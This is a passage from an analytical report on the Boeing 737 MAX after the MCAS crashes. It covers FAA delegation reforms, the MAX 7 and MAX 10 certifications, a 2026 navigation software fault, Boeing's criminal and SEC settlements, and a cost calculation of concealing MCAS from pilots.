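The Act bars the FAA from delegating compliance findings on an airliner's critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors. Under this rule, the agency would have had to examine the four-second figure before handing the MCAS safety analysis to Boeing. However, validation depends on the quality of the underlying research, and the international review panel had found no research supporting this figure.

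The Act also protects the authorized representatives by barring company supervisors from interfering with their work. The agency must approve new representatives and provide advisers from its own staff. The manufacturer still pays the representatives, so their conflict of loyalties remains, though it is now easier to police.

### The deadline for crew alerts

Congress also tried to end the exception that had let the MAX keep its old cockpit alerts. After two years, the Act would bar the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, were still uncertified as the deadline approached.

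Boeing argued that pilots who move between versions of the MAX are safer if the alerts are the same in each. It had used the same argument for making the MAX resemble the NG. The argument had some merit, but it would also have justified keeping the old alerts indefinitely.

Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reported that Congress waived the deadline for both models in December 2022 but required improvements across the MAX fleet. The amended law applies the full alerting standard only to designs submitted for approval on or after 27 December 2020. For the MAX, it requires a "synthetic enhanced" angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents to these.

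According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the deadlines for the additions are counted from the date the MAX 10 is certified. Starting one year after that date, a new MAX must have them to receive an airworthiness certificate, and after three years nobody may operate any MAX without them. The compromise spared Boeing a cockpit redesign, but it also extended the improvements to aircraft already in service, which a rule about new certificates would not have covered.

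### Whether delegation improved

The Act required an expert panel to examine safety culture at manufacturers with delegated powers, and the panel reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had changed how it managed its authorized representatives, which left less room for interference, but managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through pay or furlough rankings. The panel also thought Boeing gave human factors less weight than their importance to safety warranted, and that pilots had too little say in design.

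These findings matter because they came more than three years after the Act and concerned the same weaknesses as the MCAS investigations. They suggest that the law changed reporting lines sooner than it changed how employees expected managers to treat them.

In October 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective, and made 16 recommendations. The audit followed the in-flight blowout of a panel on an almost new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in January 2024, a public failure of quality control. Because the audit concerned how Boeing built aircraft, it provides little evidence of whether the FAA would now catch a design like the original MCAS.

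When the MAX returned to service, the FAA kept the authority to issue each new aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again for the MAX and the 787, with the FAA and Boeing taking alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said a review of Boeing's production quality had made it confident enough to do this, and that its inspectors could spend the time they saved watching the production line. The change restored part of Boeing's authority over finished aircraft, which is separate from the authority to approve parts of a design, the issue with MCAS.

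The certification of the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 is more informative about design work. The FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts, and had required design changes and further analysis where necessary. It had known too little about MCAS in these same areas. This is the agency's account of its own conduct, but the process took almost a decade, which at least makes it hard to argue that the FAA rushed the aircraft through.

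### The MAX 7, the MAX 10 and the enhanced angle-of-attack system

The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, called it the first commercial aircraft approved under the Act's full requirements. Congress had amended those requirements, so the MAX 10 could be certified without the central display of faults that most modern airliners have.

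It does have the enhanced angle-of-attack system, which tackles what the 2020 repairs had left undone. Instead of only comparing the vanes, Boeing wrote software that checks each one against how a vane should behave at that point in the flight. The company has described three of the five checks:

- As the aircraft lifts off, the vane should swing briefly to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has gained speed, the vane should settle near zero.
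- A vane that jumps to a very high angle and loses the current to its heater has probably hit something, such as a bird.

If an angle-of-attack vane fails a check, the software blocks its reading or substitutes a default value to keep the error out of the speed and altitude displays. The pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message that shows whether the left or right vane failed. If a fault gets past the checks and sets off the stick shaker, they can pull a switch to stop the shaking.

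The second check looks well suited to a miscalibrated vane like Lion Air's, and the third closely fits the bird strike that American and French investigators suspected on flight 302. Boeing's engineers also searched several million flight records from the NG and the MAX, found every case of a failed vane, and concluded that the new checks would have caught them all. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own analysis of past failures. A vane could still fail in a new way, so there is good reason to have the switch as well.

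Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (July 2026) listed the system as part of the basic design of both the MAX 7 and the MAX 10. The amended law requires the improvements on new MAX aircraft of every version by October 2027 and on those already in service by October 2029, almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

### The flight-guidance fault of 2026

A different software problem briefly delayed the MAX 10's certification. It affected vertical navigation (VNAV), which steers the aircraft through the altitudes and speeds programmed for its route. If a crew abandoned a precision approach and then changed the programmed route, VNAV could disengage. According to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*, the aircraft could then switch to a simpler mode in which the pilots have to manage the altitude and speed limits themselves.

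The Canadian carrier WestJet first told Boeing about the fault in November 2024. In February 2025 Boeing concluded that it was not a safety issue, but after operators supplied more information it began a formal safety review. It informed all 737 operators in August 2026, 21 months after the first report. *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*, in The Jerusalem Post, relayed a report that Boeing had told no other customer in the meantime.

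The public learned of the fault from The Wall Street Journal on 26 September. Boeing told Reuters that it had given operators information reinforcing existing procedures for such cases, as reported in KSL's *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports*. An FAA review board met on 2 October and found no safety concern, because the pilots kept full control and the indications they received were "clear and unambiguous". Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* that the fault would still increase pilots' workload at a critical moment. The FAA issued a non-mandatory bulletin and certified the MAX 10 with the fault uncorrected. Boeing expected its next software update in 2028 but was trying to release it sooner.

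The table sets this beside the handling of MCAS.

| | MCAS | VNAV fault |
|---|---|---|
| What pilots knew beforehand | Most did not know the system existed | They knew the function and used it routinely |
| Effect of the failure | The stabilizer moved nose-down repeatedly | Automatic guidance became unavailable |
| What told the crew | Several alarms, none of which named MCAS | A change of mode that the FAA considered clear |
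| When Boeing told all operators | November 2018, after the first crash | August 2026, 21 months after an airline's report |
| FAA's first formal response | Emergency directive | Voluntary bulletin |

The VNAV fault is far less dangerous than a false MCAS command, which crews had to counter as it pushed the nose down. Pilots who lose VNAV lose only help with a task they are trained to do themselves. The FAA's reasoning is also sounder this time, because it relies on pilots noticing a change in something they already understand.

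Boeing's slowness to tell its customers is harder to defend. As with MCAS, its engineers judged that pilots could cope, and most of those pilots were not warned, though Boeing could easily have warned them. A crew climbing away from an abandoned landing is busy, and would notice sooner that VNAV had disengaged if it knew this might happen. It is also unclear whether the FAA knew of the fault when it certified the MAX 7, with the affected software, on 3 August.

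The airlines were in a much stronger position than they had been with MCAS. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US carriers had avoided the new software for years because of several glitches and kept using a version nearly a decade old. After Boeing told them about the VNAV fault, Southwest and United said they would not accept new aircraft with the fault and asked for the earlier version.

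## What hiding the system saved and what it cost

Boeing estimated that full simulator training for the MAX would have cost it $243.6 million. In the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the company accepted that it gained this sum by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. In January 2020, less than three years after the MAX entered service, Boeing put the cost of the crashes and the grounding at 76 times that amount.

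### Boeing's losses

Ten months into the grounding, Boeing calculated its extra expenses for the MAX at $18.6 billion, according to CBS News' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997 as 737 Max costs rise*. Fortune (2020) gave a rounded breakdown:

- about $9 billion that Boeing had already disclosed
- $2.6 billion more for concessions to customers
- $2.6 billion in higher production costs
- $4 billion for restarting production and deliveries

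Boeing (2020) forecast the $4 billion and expected to record most of it over the coming year. Some analysts thought the charges were too low.

Boeing's airliner deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and its commercial airplane division went from an operating profit of $7.8 billion to a loss of $6.7 billion. These figures partly overlap with the $18.6 billion, so they can't be added to it. Boeing (2021) blamed its poor 2020 results on both the pandemic and the grounding, so the MAX's cost after 2019 is hard to isolate.

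Civil claims were still adding to Boeing's costs in August 2026. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reported a $29 million award to relatives of an engineer who died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Boeing may not bear all of these costs. It was in arbitration over insurance coverage for that crash, according to Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row*.

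### What Boeing admitted in 2021

On 7 January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The same day they filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) put the total at $2.51 billion:

- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty
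- $500 million for the families of the people who died
- $1.77 billion for airlines that had lost money through the grounding

Much of the headline figure was not new money, because Boeing could count its earlier payments to airlines toward the $1.77 billion. The penalty equaled Boeing's admitted gain and was at the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range.

The agreed facts concern two technical pilots whom prosecutors did not name. One is clearly Mark Forkner, because the document quotes emails that the House investigation had attributed to him. In June 2015, he and others told the FAA's training evaluators that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. This was true at the time, but Boeing later extended the system's range from roughly Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which covers nearly the aircraft's entire speed range.

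On 15 November 2016, Forkner encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator. He messaged his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. A week later Forkner asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft training report, saying the system operated outside normal flight. Boeing admitted that both men knew by then that the evaluators misunderstood MCAS, and that the two men kept quiet to protect Level B.

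The messages suggest that Forkner had not meant to mislead anyone before that day, but they also make his later requests much harder to explain as a mistake.

Boeing's admission covers only part of how MCAS stayed hidden. The conspiracy it admitted to began in November 2016, after Boeing had redesigned the system and three months after the FAA had provisionally approved Level B training. The charge did not cover MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its hazard ratings or the 2013 plan to present it as part of Speed Trim.

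Prosecutors also found that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. They noted that other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the wider range. In a statement quoted by Inside Defense, Boeing said the agreement was based on the conduct of "two former Boeing employees". That accurately describes the charge, but the two pilots were protecting a target that the program's leaders had set years earlier.

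### The SEC settlement and Forkner's acquittal

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Dennis Muilenburg, its former chief executive, agreed to pay $1 million. According to the SEC (2022), both knew after the first crash that MCAS was a continuing safety issue but still reassured the public about the aircraft.

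The SEC's order, quoted in a database run by NYU Law, described a "failure to exercise reasonable care" in statements made in November 2018 and April 2019. DW's *Boeing to pay $200 million over misleading info on 737 MAX* (2022) also reported a finding of negligence. Neither Boeing nor Muilenburg admitted wrongdoing, according to the Daily Herald's *Boeing pays $200 million to settle SEC charges over 737 Max*. The settlement therefore provides little evidence about why pilots were not told of MCAS before the crashes, but it is relevant to the months between them, when Boeing was publicly defending an aircraft it was working to change.

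A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. One Mile at Time's *Boeing Avoids 737 MAX Crash Prosecution & “Felon” Label* mentions the acquittal in its account of the later settlement. The jury decided that prosecutors had not proved their case beyond a reasonable doubt, which does not mean it found his statements to the FAA accurate.

Boeing's admission is hard to reconcile with Forkner's acquittal. A company may accept damaging facts to avoid a trial, and Forkner was not a party to Boeing's agreement. The only jury to hear a criminal case over MCAS acquitted him, so the official finding that he acted with intent comes from the negotiated agreement, not a court.

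Despite its earlier admission, Boeing pleaded not guilty at an arraignment in January 2023, according to the case history in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

### The breach, the rejected plea and the dismissal

In May 2024, prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate program for preventing fraud. They said Boeing had not done enough about problems in its factories, including assembly work done out of order, missing records of removed parts, and employees who stamped unfinished jobs as complete. The finding allowed prosecutors to revive the original charge, though it involved no new evidence about MCAS.

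Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) proposed a fine of $487.2 million, the legal maximum, with credit for the half Boeing had already paid. The company would also have served three years' probation under an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December, so Boeing was never convicted.

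The two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. Boeing would not have to plead guilty, and a compliance consultant replaced the monitor. The new money came to $1.14 billion:

- $243.6 million for the rest of the fine
- $444.5 million for the victims' families
- $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programs

About 40 percent of the total was therefore money that Boeing would spend on itself.

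The agreement contains Boeing's strongest admission of intent. The company accepted that the facts established the conspiracy beyond a reasonable doubt and promised not to contradict them in public, though no jury would test them. The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) said the agreement secured immediate benefits and avoided the risk of a trial. Fortune (2025) reported that prosecutors feared a verdict that would spare Boeing any further punishment. Their fear was reasonable because they had already lost the case against Forkner.

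Relatives of more than 110 victims supported the settlement, favored a settlement of some kind or did not object, while others wanted a trial. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (quoted in the Insurance Journal).

Some of the families appealed, and three Fifth Circuit judges ruled against them on 31 March 2026. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because the agreement no longer bound anyone. It also held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that the court had no jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal served the public interest. The judges did not decide whether a court can ever set aside an agreement of this kind.

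In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer objected that the Fifth Circuit had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The complaint has some force, because a lower court had found in 2023 that prosecutors broke the law by not consulting the families about the first agreement, and the families never obtained a remedy. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported in May that the court had refused to rehear the appeals. Prosecutors can still bring the charge back if Boeing breaks the new agreement during its two-year term.

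In October 2022, O'Connor ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately" harmed the families, which made them crime victims in law. This ruling came closest to connecting the deception with the deaths, but O'Connor was deciding who had rights in the case, not whether Boeing was guilty. None of these proceedings determined what Boeing's senior managers had intended when they made Level B a goal.

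### Whether sellers have a reason to keep automation controllable

One could conclude from Boeing's losses that the market already discourages companies from hiding automation. A company that sells a system its customers cannot control will pay compensation, lose sales and damage its reputation, so it has a commercial reason to keep people in control.

Some of the evidence supports this. Boeing lost many times what it had saved, and in January 2020 it recommended the simulator training it had spent years avoiding. When Southwest and United learned of the navigation fault in 2026, they refused to accept new aircraft that had it, which shows that airlines can put pressure on Boeing over a fault they know about.

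Before the crashes, though, airlines had pushed Boeing the other way, most clearly in Southwest's contract. The airline bought the aircraft, but its pilots had to supervise the software, and they and the passengers bore most of the physical risk. An airline could easily see the savings from a short computer course but not the danger, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual.

The main weakness of the market argument is that customers can't penalize a seller for a dangerous system if the seller hides it from them. Lion Air did ask about simulator training, but Boeing talked the airline out of it.

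The benefits also came sooner than the harm. Boeing could advertise Level B from 2014 and deliver aircraft with it from 2017, while a crash might come decades later or never. The gap was even wider for employees, who might leave before a crash happened. Forkner worried in 2014 that he would be blamed for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars" if it lost Level B. According to the agreed facts, he left the company in July 2018, three months before the first crash.

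Buyers also returned once regulators had approved the repaired aircraft. Orders for the MAX came to about 750 in 2021, 700 in 2022 and nearly 1,000 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). These orders suggest that a manufacturer with only one large competitor can recover much of its business after a disaster. They do not show that buyers were indifferent to what had happened, since the aircraft had been made safer.

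The criminal penalties would have been a weak deterrent by themselves. The 2021 penalty only took back what Boeing had saved, so even a company certain of being caught would have been no worse off than if it had paid for the training. The 2025 agreement doubled the penalty, but that was still less than 3 percent of Boeing's estimated losses.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that hiding a system like MCAS saves a company *S* but adds a probability *p* of a disaster that would cost the company *L*. Hiding it is profitable on average if *S* is greater than *p* × *L*, so the break-even added probability is *S* ÷ *L*.

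The table uses three estimates of the saving. Two are what Boeing might have owed Southwest at $1 million per aircraft, based on the airline's orders in January 2017. The third is the gain Boeing admitted. The higher loss figure is Boeing's January 2020 estimate plus $1.63 billion for the criminal and SEC penalties and the two funds for victims' families. It leaves out the $1.77 billion for airlines, which overlaps with the concessions Boeing had already counted.

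| Saving | Break-even if the loss is $18.6 billion | Break-even if the loss is $20.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million (Southwest's firm orders) | 1.1%, or 1 in 93 | 1.0%, or 1 in 101 |
| $243.6 million (Boeing's admitted gain) | 1.3%, or 1 in 76 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| $391 million (Southwest's firm orders and options) | 2.1%, or 1 in 48 | 1.9%, or 1 in 52 |

On these figures, Boeing could expect to lose money by hiding MCAS if doing so added more than about a 1 or 2 percent chance of a disaster over the life of the fleet. For the gain Boeing admitted, the break-even point was 0.013 expected crashes. The FAA's December 2018 estimate was 15 crashes, so Boeing could expect a loss even if that estimate was 1,000 times too high.

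But Boeing did not have that estimate when it left MCAS out of the manual. Its safety analysis implied that the chance of a crash was close to zero. Someone who believed the analysis could have known exactly how much a disaster would cost and still seen no financial reason to tell pilots more. The threat of a large loss deters a company only if it judges the risk roughly correctly, and Boeing's estimate of the risk was much too low.

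The result also depends on what counts as a saving. Boeing had promised easy training to many airlines, and the promise may have won it orders. If it led to 100 extra sales, at Moody's estimate of $12 million to $15 million in profit per aircraft, the saving would grow by $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, and the break-even probability would rise to about 8 or 9 percent. Without those extra sales, the break-even probability would still rise from 1.3 percent to 3.4 percent for a company that expected the disaster ten years after the saving and discounted future money at 10 percent a year.

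Boeing could have described MCAS in the manual and still asked for Level B training, and the FAA might have agreed. If disclosure had a 50% chance of leading to simulator training, the expected saving from concealment was half as large, and so was the break-even probability. The cost of later lawsuits would lower that probability further.

The loss figure is also uncertain. It was estimated during the grounding and reflects two crashes in five months. One crash followed by a quick repair would have cost less. Concealment doesn't explain all of the risk, since the Ethiopian crew had written instructions for the failure and still crashed.

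The calculation counts only Boeing's money, so it includes the deaths of 346 people only through some of the payments to their families. A risk that looks profitable by this measure could still be indefensible. There is no evidence that anyone at Boeing made such a calculation. It tests whether the company's financial interest would have protected pilots, and that interest would have done so only if Boeing had already understood the danger.

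### Other explanations

Money may explain less of Boeing's conduct than this suggests. An honest mistake by its engineers is probably the best explanation for the design itself. They discussed a false sensor reading in 2016 and wrote down why they thought it was acceptable. Nothing in their emails suggests that they expected a crash and went ahead anyway, and Boeing's own test pilots flew the aircraft.

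What Boeing told other people is harder to explain as honest error. The 2013 group discussed the effect on training and certification when it chose how to describe MCAS. Boeing has admitted that two of its pilots learned in November 2016 that the FAA had outdated information, and that they did not correct it.

The way Boeing divided up its work explains more of the silence before that date. Forkner found out about the low-speed version by accident, seven and a half months after the program's leaders approved it. He then had to ask a senior engineer to confirm it, and the engineer referred him to other specialists for details.

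The FAA was similarly divided. Its training evaluators had a separate chain of command from the certification staff who had heard about MCAS's wider range.

After the crashes, Boeing moved its engineers and technical pilots out of the business units and under the chief engineer, and it set new rules for how those pilots communicate with regulators. These were sensible responses to a real communication problem, but poor communication cannot explain why someone who has the information decides to withhold it.

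Weak regulation allowed the omission, but Boeing asked for it because it wanted to avoid training. If the disclosure rules in the 2020 Act had already applied, that wish would have had much less effect.

Commercial pressure explains why the decisions so often went the same way, which the other explanations do not. Boeing rejected synthetic airspeed partly because of training, played down the novelty of MCAS, asked the FAA to leave it out of the manual and discouraged airlines from using simulators. Each choice helped to keep training short. If these had been unrelated mistakes, we would expect some to have given pilots more information than they needed.

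This argument has a limit because congressional investigators and prosecutors were looking for evidence of pressure. They had less reason to publish documents in which Boeing spent money on safety without dispute. Even so, Level B appears in the program's formal objectives, its advertising and the contract with its largest American customer, as well as in a few embarrassing messages.

The most convincing account combines these causes. Boeing's engineers sincerely underestimated the danger, and the commercial target gave their colleagues a reason to accept that judgment. The divisions within Boeing and the FAA kept the people who might have objected from learning what had changed. Almost everyone involved believed that the pilots would cope, so nobody had to weigh simulator training against the risk of a crash.
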